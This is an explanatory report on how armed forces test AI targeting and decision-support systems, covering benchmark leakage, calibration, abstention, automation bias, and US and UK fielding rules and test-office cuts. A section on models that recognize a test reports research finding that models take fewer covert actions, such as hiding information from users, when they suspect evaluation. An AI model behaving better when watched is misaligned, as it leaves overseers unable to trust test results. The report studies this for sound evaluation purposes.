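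The audit also found leakage. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting whose name was not in the problem description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the name from the software's release notes. OpenAI also used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details of the benchmark, and each reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The audit gives good reason to distrust the scores, but readers cannot use it to correct them because OpenAI does not report what share of the 500 problems had leaked.

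OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the replacement's tasks are broken. The best models pass 80.3 percent of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, at least one task in ten is both broken and passed. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass.

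An army's engineers can leak test images into the training data when they correct errors, even though its images of launchers may be secret and so unlikely to reach the web. Suppose the detector gets 200 test images wrong and the engineers add them to its training data. A large network will probably memorize them, and the score on the old test could rise from 98 to nearly 100 percent without any improvement on new images. To measure the effect of the correction, the engineers need test images they have not used for training.

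Seif and colleagues describe a division of labour that could help. Contractors hold the training data, while the US Defense Department often has sensitive data that it cannot share with them. The department sees this partly as an obstacle, because the contractors cannot train on those data. But that also makes the data useful for testing.

### Models that recognize a test

Some recent language models can often tell whether they are being tested, at least when asked. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. The best models distinguished the two kinds much better than chance, though not as well as people did.

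There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. Changing that reasoning also changed the behaviour, which suggests that recognizing the test was part of the cause. A low rate of bad behaviour in a test may therefore understate the rate in use, and retraining on failures found in tests could teach a model to behave well mainly in situations that look like tests.

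A simple image classifier has no such ability, so this problem doesn't affect the launcher detector. It could affect a language model that summarizes intelligence or plans operations, especially if the test scenarios are obviously artificial.

### Does every improvement make something else worse?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in a policy brief on AI in military decision-making that methods for making AI more robust tend to involve trade-offs, "solving one problem but potentially worsening another". *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), an earlier CSET paper, discusses a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in systems that defend computer networks.

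The shortcut experiments and the extra errors from Yan's penalty support the claim. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds that an update can make a model vulnerable to deliberate tampering that the old version withstood on the same inputs.

But a trade-off can be very favourable. When Li and colleagues used a method that corrected for both shortcuts in UrbanCars, accuracy on the usual mix of pictures fell from 97.6 to 89.0 percent, while accuracy on pictures with both an unusual background and an unusual object rose from 28 to 89 percent. Their own method did better on both, reaching 96.7 and 91 percent. It trains a separate final layer of the network on each kind of altered image, then weights the layers' answers by which alteration the new image most resembles.

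Whether to accept even that small loss of accuracy depends on where the army will use the model. If only one picture in 400 is unusual in both ways, the gain on those pictures adds less than 0.2 points to the average, while accuracy on the usual mix falls by 0.9 points. In a new region where most backgrounds and objects are unusual, the corrected model would be far better.

CSET's claim is therefore a reasonable warning to look for side effects, but it does not always hold. Like stress tests, the successful methods work only for shortcuts that developers already know about, such as the carton watermark.

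### What testing and retraining achieve

Repeated correction can still improve a model. The larger network in Yan's experiment corrected nearly twice as many errors as it introduced, and Project Maven's scores in Ukraine recovered after its contractors retrained the models on new images. New errors are a reason to test an update carefully, but they don't justify keeping a much worse model.

Suppose the engineers retrain the launcher detector and compare both versions on 10,000 fresh images. The old version makes 200 mistakes. The new one corrects 140 of them but makes 60 new ones, for a total of 120. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the army has good evidence that the new version is better on images from this source. But the analysts who use the detector may have learned where the old version tended to fail, and that knowledge will not help them with the 60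 new mistakes.

Engineers can also keep every image that a past version got wrong and require each new version to classify them all correctly. This is a sensible way to prevent old errors from returning. But even a perfect result on 500 such images would not show that the error rate is below any particular limit, because the engineers chose images that past versions got wrong and have probably trained on them since. To establish such a limit, they would still need as many new, randomly chosen images as the rule of three requires.

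## Can the model or its operator catch the errors in use?

Some errors survive both testing and retraining, but they do harm only if somebody acts on them. The model can flag outputs that are likely to be wrong, and a person can check the output before using it. Both safeguards catch many errors, but they work least well when the model is confident and the case looks ordinary, as happens with many surprising errors.

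### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible answer, and the highest probability serves as the model's confidence. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence will be correct.

To measure calibration, testers sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

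calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model has 80 percent confidence on 600 images and gets 480 right, and 99 percent confidence on another 400 and gets 360 right. Its accuracy in the first group is 80 percent, equal to its confidence. Its accuracy in the second is 90 percent, 9 points below its confidence, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points.

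Researchers reported in 2005 that neural networks were usually well calibrated on tasks with two classes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the much deeper networks of its time were more accurate but overconfident. One network with 110 layers had a calibration error of 16.5 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Once such a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in those answers. The network then becomes just as confident on new images, where it is right less often.

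A simple correction, temperature scaling, works well. Before computing probabilities, a classifier gives each answer i a raw score zᵢ. Engineers divide all the scores by one number T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

With two possible answers whose scores are 4 and 0, the confidence is 98 percent if T = 1 and 88 percent if T = 2. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of held-out examples. This adjustment reduced the calibration error of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 points. It does not correct any mistakes, because the answer with the highest score stays the same.

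Good calibration is also not enough to locate errors. If the invented launcher detector had 98 percent confidence on every test image, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 98 percent of them. But its confidence would not help identify the 200 images it got wrong.

Newer image models need less correction. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 models and found that some of the most accurate recent ones were also among the best calibrated. Network design seemed to matter more than the amount of pretraining. Increasing the pretraining data for one family of models from 1.3 million to 300 million images improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration.

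Language models can lose calibration during the second phase of their training. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that this phase raised its calibration error from under 1 point to about 7. That result covers one older model and one type of question, so it is weak evidence about current models, particularly when they write long answers.

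### Calibration in the field

A model that is calibrated on a test set can become miscalibrated when the mix of cases changes, even if the images look the same. If a calibrated launcher detector gives an alarm 90 percent confidence on the balanced test set, the odds that the alarm is correct are 9 to 1. On the road described earlier, where one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, the odds are 999 times lower, or 1 to 111. Even an alarm with 99.9 percent confidence is right only half the time there. Engineers can correct the confidence scores if they know how common launchers are, but an army often won't know that.

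Changes in the images are harder to correct for. Minderer and colleagues tested their models on blurred, pixelated and otherwise damaged photographs and found that calibration generally got worse as the damage increased. Calibration declined more slowly in the newest designs, and larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on these images. These results are encouraging but don't guarantee good calibration under a particular change. A new type of camera worsened the calibration of at least one of the retinal models described earlier, and the Air Force's experimental targeting program remained confident when most of its answers were wrong.

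### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Abstention means the model gives no answer and passes the case to a person or another system. The usual method is to set a confidence threshold and refer every case below it. A higher threshold leaves fewer errors among the cases the model answers but creates more work for people.

Suppose the launcher detector is well calibrated and its 10,000 test images fall into three groups:

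| Confidence | Images | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 8,000 | 40 |
| 95% | 1,600 | 80 |
| 80% | 400 | 80 |

If the army refers only the 400 least certain images to analysts, the model's error rate on the rest falls from 2 to 1.25 percent. If it also refers the 1,600 in the middle group, the rate falls to 0.5 percent. Together, these two groups make up a fifth of the images and contain four fifths of the model's errors.

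But the analysts also make mistakes, and they get the hardest images. The model would have made 160 errors on the 2,000 referred images. Analysts who are right on 96 percent of them would make 80, so the total would fall from 200 to 120. Analysts who are right on 92 percent would make 160, and the total would not fall at all. At 84 percent, the rate at which soldiers reportedly identified tanks in the comparison with Maven, they would make 320. An army therefore has to test its analysts on the images the model refers, not on a random sample.

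The threshold cannot catch the 40 errors in the top group. Better calibration would not remove them, because a calibrated confidence of 99.5 percent still means one answer in 200 is wrong. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for such errors. The researchers first calibrated all their classifiers, so that the confident errors they found would reflect systematic faults rather than poor calibration.

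### Answers in the form of a set

Conformal prediction is a method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any classifier, however badly calibrated. Suppose a version of the launcher detector names the type of vehicle, and the army wants the right type to be in the set 90 percent of the time. The engineers proceed as follows:

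1. They set aside 999 labelled images that they have not used for training.
2. For each image, they compute a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right label. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the threshold, q.
4. For each new image, they include every label for which 1 − p is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30 percent. If an image gets 55 percent for "launcher", 35 percent for "crane" and 10 percent for "bus", the set is {launcher, crane}, and an analyst has to decide between them. If an image gets 95 percent for "launcher", the set contains only that label.

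The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The score therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the right label. In general, with n held-out images and a permitted failure rate of α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

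However, the 90 percent is an average over all images. Suppose nine vehicles in ten are common types, and the sets for these types contain the right label 95 percent of the time. If the sets for rare types contain the right label only 45 percent of the time, the average is still 90 percent (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90).

Engineers can give each vehicle type its own threshold if they have enough images of each. A 90 percent guarantee requires at least nine images of a type, and a 99 percent guarantee requires at least 99. With only three images of the unusual launcher variant, a useful threshold can guarantee at most 75 percent.

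They also have to name the groups in advance, which may be impossible for Feldman's rare groups. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), Barber, Candès and colleagues asked whether a method could guarantee 90 percent for every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases, without knowing the groups or assuming anything about the distribution. One crude solution is to raise the overall guarantee to 99.9 percent. Even if every failure then fell in one group that makes up 1 percent of cases, the sets would fail on only 10 percent of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. The sets would usually have to be too large to be much help to an analyst.

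The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because a new image is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order. If the engineers set q = 0.7 using desert images, and the model gives the right label less than 30 percent probability on four in ten snow images, the sets for snow images will contain the right label only 60 percent of the time. The sets may not get larger as a warning, because a model that confidently labels a snow-covered launcher as a truck will return a set containing only "truck".

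### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether the input resembles the training data. A network can be very confident about inputs unlike anything it was trained on, so checking only for low confidence can miss them.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks, a widely used type, can become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. These networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a straight-line function in each. In the outermost regions, the gap between the scores for two answers usually keeps growing as the input moves away from the data. If the gap is 2x for an input x, confidence is 88 percent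 at x = 1 and 99.995 percent at x = 5. Temperature scaling only makes confidence rise more slowly, and a confidence threshold doesn't flag these inputs because the confidence is high.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. It also doesn't apply to every type of model, since some older networks give all answers nearly equal probability when an input is far from the training data.

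Hein and colleagues reduced the problem in image classifiers by adding noise images to the training data and penalizing confident answers on those images and slightly altered versions of them. The classifiers became less confident on noise and on pictures from unrelated collections, and stayed about as accurate on their original task. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, a confidence threshold can then separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

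Any detector of unfamiliar inputs also has limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves that, in several scenarios, no algorithm trained only on familiar cases can reliably come close to the best possible detector. The training data contain no unfamiliar cases, so they can't show whether tomorrow's unknown vehicles will look almost like ordinary trucks or like nothing seen before. A detector strict enough to catch vehicles that look almost like trucks would reject many real trucks, while a more lenient one would let those vehicles through, and the army can't tell from the training data which detector it will need.

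Detection may still work in practice despite these proofs. Fang and Li note that some of the conditions behind the proofs may not hold in practice, and they identify settings in which detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, say that detection works reasonably well in practice and that the existing theory is too pessimistic. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, in which the number of examples needed may vary from one problem to another. Under that definition, though, an army won't know how many examples it needs if it doesn't know what it will encounter.

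Some changes are easy to detect without machine learning. A drone records its height, camera angle and position, so ordinary software can flag an image taken from an angle the engineers never tested. Neither this check nor a learned detector would flag an image of the launcher on an open road at noon, because nothing about it looks unfamiliar.

### Do people follow wrong advice?

If the model gives no warning, the operator is the next safeguard. Operators can fail by trusting a wrong output (automation bias) or by rejecting a correct one (algorithm aversion). Both errors have contributed to military accidents with older automated systems. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification, and crews' habit of relying on it, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct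 information from the ship's combat system, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this problem in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft. In most of these, an adviser recommended an answer after the participant gave one, and the participant could switch to it. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been "extensively" tested or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

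People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The switching rates alone are weak evidence for that conclusion because they include both good and bad changes. People with the most knowledge may have rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. The share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one is more informative. Among participants with little confidence in their own ability, that share was about half for those who knew little about AI and nearly 70 percent for those who knew a lot. But few people were at the top of the knowledge scale, with only 25 of the roughly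 9,000 participants answering both factual questions about AI correctly.

The task was also very hard for most participants, who averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice, so the experiment may not show how trained analysts behave.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

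The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the AI's wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, skill and knowledge of AI. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets' rate could plausibly be from 4 to 12 percent.

The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets had also chosen a military career and were much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Within the combined group, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. This is evidence against the idea that teaching operators about AI is enough,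 although other parts of the cadets' training may still have helped.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates aversion because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser seemed more reliable. They did so in 8.5 percent of rounds when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. This is sensible, but it means that a good test score can make people less likely to question the errors the test missed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made more automation errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with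 aids whose accuracy varied.

In this experiment, everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice. Analysts often see the system's output first, or see only what it has selected. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems shape a decision before a person becomes involved, for example by producing a ranked list of targets. They also warn that operators who repeatedly defer to a system may lose the skill to make the assessment themselves. The memo presents no experiments on either effect, but the first follows from how a list works, since an analyst who sees only the list can reject a bus on it but can't notice a launcher that the model left off.

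### Training operators and models together

Stadelmann and colleagues argue that asking people to supervise a system is not enough, because people with little to do lose attention and start approving its output automatically. They propose "co-learning labs", in which a team exercises with the model it will use in the field. In their example, a rescue team has to identify an isolated soldier under time pressure. During exercises, the team leader learns when the model tends to be overconfident or miss something. Engineers use recordings of the exercises to adapt the model to that leader, for instance by drawing her attention to things she tends to overlook.

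Stadelmann and colleagues have not tested this proposal, and they call part of it speculative. They leave experiments to future work, including one that would compare training methods by how well operators detect errors under stress. They acknowledge that training could also make people overconfident.

Exercises would probably help most with frequent errors. If the model often fails in snow, a team will notice after a few missions. But in an exercise with 500 images, a model that is right 98 percent of the time makes only about ten mistakes, and an error that occurs once in 10,000 images has about a 5 percent chance of appearing. Each team would also have its own adapted version of the model, which would need its own tests.

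Even without the adaptation, operators would benefit from practising on images that engineers have chosen because the model gets them wrong. They would see many more errors than in normal use, though only of types that somebody had already found.

### How much harm is left?

These safeguards reduce the harm from false alarms more than the harm from missed targets. Suppose 20 of the launcher detector's 40 confident errors were false alarms and 20 were missed launchers. On a real road with 100,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, the detector would raise about 400 confident false alarms and about 80 confident correct ones. If analysts accepted wrong alarms at the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, they would pass on 33 of the 400, or 73 at the civilians' rate. These rates come from a quick exercise with aircraft, so they only illustrate the scale. Analysts who see five false alarms for every real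 launcher would probably become more suspicious, and might dismiss some real launchers too.

On that road, the model would confidently miss only about one launcher in 250, but the analysts would have almost no chance of catching a miss. If they checked a random 1 percent of the vehicles the model had not flagged, they would have a 1 percent chance of finding any particular missed launcher. Radar or intercepted messages would be more likely to reveal it, provided they do not fail in the same situations as the camera.

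A threshold or a prediction set reduces harm only if someone has time to examine the cases it flags. Stadelmann and colleagues note that human oversight works best when operators can evaluate the output independently and have time to do so, but can do harm when workload or time pressure leads them to approve outputs without checking. If the model mistakes a bus for a launcher, a second drone pass from another angle may reveal the mistake. An analyst who has ten seconds and only the original image is much more likely to miss it.

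## What do armed forces require before fielding, and how is it carried out?

Armed forces can decide what evidence a model needs, and who must approve it, before anyone relies on it in the field. The United States has published some of the most detailed rules. They are strictest for weapons that choose their own targets and largely don't cover software that only recommends targets to people. US forces reportedly used such software on a large scale in 2026. Since 2025, the Pentagon has also cut its independent test office and ordered its staff to adopt new AI models within weeks of their release.

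### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers two kinds of weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must go through rigorous hardware and software checks, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. The results must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an adversary who adapts, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limited. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input.

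The directive does not set a maximum error rate, but it makes one of the department's under secretaries responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without such a threshold, two test teams could interpret "sufficient confidence" very differently. One might accept 300 cases without a mistake, which rules out an error rate above 1 percent, while the other might want 30,000.

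The armed services must also test any changes they make to a system after its first operational test, and watch for changes in its design or where it operates that call for more testing. As written, these requirements address both the side effects of retraining and the fall in accuracy on new terrain.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. There are exceptions, such as weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision and aim only at objects, not people. If an army adapted the invented launcher detector to three different uses, the directive would treat them as follows:

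| Use of the detector | Does the directive apply? | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| On an unarmed drone, to alert analysts | No | None |
| In a missile that attacks only launchers an operator has selected | Yes | None |
| In a missile that finds and attacks launchers by itself | Yes | Before development and before fielding |

A modified weapon needs new senior approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Using the third missile in snow for the first time might well require new approval. Retraining its detector on a few more images probably would not, even though the new version could fail on vehicles that the old one recognized. The new version would still need tests, but the senior officials might never see the results.

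On 5 June 2026 the president signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there seem to have been no reports of a new version by early November.

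Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, asking how Hegseth would limit the risks if the new version of the directive shortened testing. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to "friendly fire and civilian harm" (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). But an update could also improve the directive. Just Security argues that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that the Pentagon should use the update to tighten its definitions.

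### Guidance for testers

Directive 3000.09 sets the aims of testing but leaves much of the method to other documents. One of these, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), gives government test teams non-binding guidance.

The guidebook states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that results from a particular test are hard to generalize to the decision an official has to make. The Pentagon's own test specialists therefore accept the main limits of testing described in earlier sections.

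They recommend involving testers from the start of development and testing the training data as well as the model and the complete system. Testers should also help write requirements that they can check, and help plan how troops will use the system.

The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a certain property. These work only for properties that someone can state exactly. Engineers might prove that a missile's software never permits an attack outside a given area, but they can't prove that it attacks only launchers, because "launcher" has no exact definition.

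The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption in the department, has its own test frameworks, which divide testing into four areas: the model by itself, its integration with the rest of the system, its use by people, and operational tests. The launcher detector's score of 98 percent measures only the model by itself. The CDAO may now have a different name, since a Pentagon release carried by Soldier Systems (2026) refers to the office supporting Maven as the "Super Intelligence Office".

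### Software that only advises

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves a dangerous gap, because decision-support tools now recommend targets and rank courses of action. The guidebook's first edition doesn't fill this gap for tools built on language models, because it defers generative AI to later editions.

Some requirements still apply to these tools. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, every AI capability should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. Congress's defence legislation for 2026 also orders a standard framework for assessing AI models, but the team responsible had not completed it when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their memo.

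Advisory systems are usually treated differently because a person still makes the decision, but this is a weak safeguard when operators have little time or tend to follow wrong advice. Reviewing every system at a senior level would also be impractical, since the department has hundreds of AI projects, far more than three senior officials could review. But testing can be required without senior approval, as the directive already does for semi-autonomous weapons.

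Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support tools. Under their proposal, a named person would be accountable for each attack that involves such a tool, operators would have to review every target it generates, and the tool would keep records that investigators could read. CSIS goes further and proposes treating the kill chain itself, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

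### British and NATO policy and the law of war

The UK Ministry of Defence's main AI policy is broader. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), which dates from November 2024, covers AI throughout the ministry, including software that only advises. Each major defence organization must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and plan tests for the system's whole life, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Like the US directive, the policy leaves each project to decide what error rate is acceptable.

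NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a reliability principle that closely matches the American one and ties testing to well-defined uses. The principle is a political commitment that member states carry out through their own procedures. It suits the launcher detector, which has one task. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because a test of how well the model summarizes reports gives little information about how well it ranks targets.

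Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states that have joined it to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" they develop, buy or adopt. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish the results. The United Kingdom has joined the treaty. The United States has not, but Pentagon policy separately requires legal reviews of weapons.

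These reviews depend on test results. A lawyer deciding whether troops can lawfully use a missile with the launcher detector needs to know how often the detector mistakes a bus for a launcher, and under what conditions. If every test image came from one valley in summer, the lawyer has little basis for approving the missile for a city in winter.

It is less clear whether Article 36 covers software that recommends targets. "Means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want mandatory legal reviews of decision-support tools under that phrase. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes the existing framework of norms as contested and incomplete.

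New international rules may leave the same gap. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that states negotiating under a UN weapons convention agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a definition similar to the Pentagon's, and notes that a system using AI only for intelligence analysis does not necessarily meet it.

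### Cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon also needs people who can check whether its programs follow the rules. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after a series of weapon failures, to assess weapons independently of the services that buy them. Under Directive 3000.09, DOT&E judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have had rigorous and realistic tests.

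On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate any functions that the law did not require. Military Times reports that he cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, still 64 percent below the original 126. GAO's breakdown by unit accounts for only 89 of those 126, perhaps because it omits two units that the reorganization abolished. One of those units had handled emerging technologies.

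The number of programs on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, reports that 99 programs were removed, including the Army's new rifle. That would match GAO's net fall of 92 if DOT&E also added seven programs.

The staff cuts explain at most part of the decline in programs under oversight. According to Military Times, GAO found that some programs had completed their tests, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E had decided that others no longer needed its oversight. But the number of posts fell faster, so the number of programs per civilian post rose from about two before the cuts to almost four in January 2026. The real increase in workload was larger because DOT&E also lost contractors.

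DOT&E staff told GAO that they were responsible for more programs, often outside their fields. GAO found that the changes had "reduced DOT&E’s ability to oversee operational and live fire testing and evaluation" (quoted in a letter from members of the U.S. Senate, 2026).

Fast-track programs receive even less scrutiny. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active projects in one of the Pentagon's main fast-track schemes, and its staff warned that the services could use such schemes to avoid legally required tests.

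GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. Its figures cover weapons of every kind and don't show how many of the removed programs use AI.

Responsibility for testing autonomous weapons may change again. A memo of 30 September 2026 set up Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027 and try out a weapons-buying process that emphasizes rapid testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. The services already run many of their own tests under DOT&E's oversight, so the bill's effect would depend on whether that oversight extended to the new command.

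### The January 2026 AI strategy

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the department an "AI first" force. According to War on the Rocks, the strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless they are set by statute.

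The board therefore cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but it might be able to waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy. A language model that analysts use through existing software may not be part of any major weapons program, so there may be few tests that the board could not waive for it.

Thirty days is enough to run many automated benchmarks but leaves very little time for tests that need human judgement. To show that a model makes a certain serious error less than once in 10,000 cases, testers would have to check 1,000 answers a day for 30 days without finding a single such error. They would have to start again when the next version arrived.

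NSPM-11 repeated the one-month target in June. The memorandum also calls for reliable, controllable AI and standard test methods, but War on the Rocks objects that it gives no office responsibility for this and provides no money. The Pentagon has also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so orders to move quickly are not always met.

The strategy also redefined "Responsible AI", the department's name since 2021 for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's 14 October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, the term now means using models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications.

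### GAO's review of ten AI projects

GAO's October report is a rare independent look at how the Pentagon develops AI. The department had 378 AI uses in February 2026, and GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including systems for recognizing targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives their main answers:

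| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

The first answer is not necessarily a bad sign, because a team that looks for risks should find some. The third is more worrying, because monitoring is one way to notice that accuracy has fallen in new conditions. However, some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are among the 378.

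The officials were not breaking a binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction", although the department has signalled that its staff should follow them.

The Pentagon has few people to help them do so. Military Times reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts in February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished in April. A council meant to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

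### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

The best-known recent use of a language model in war was in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The figure of 13,000 strikes in 38 days comes from Pentagon data. Claude's role is less certain, since Rosen and Anderson-Samways write only that the model is "reportedly" part of Maven. "Generate and prioritize" could mean either that Claude found new targets in raw intelligence or that it sorted a list that planners had prepared over many months. Sorting an existing list would leave much less room for an invented target.

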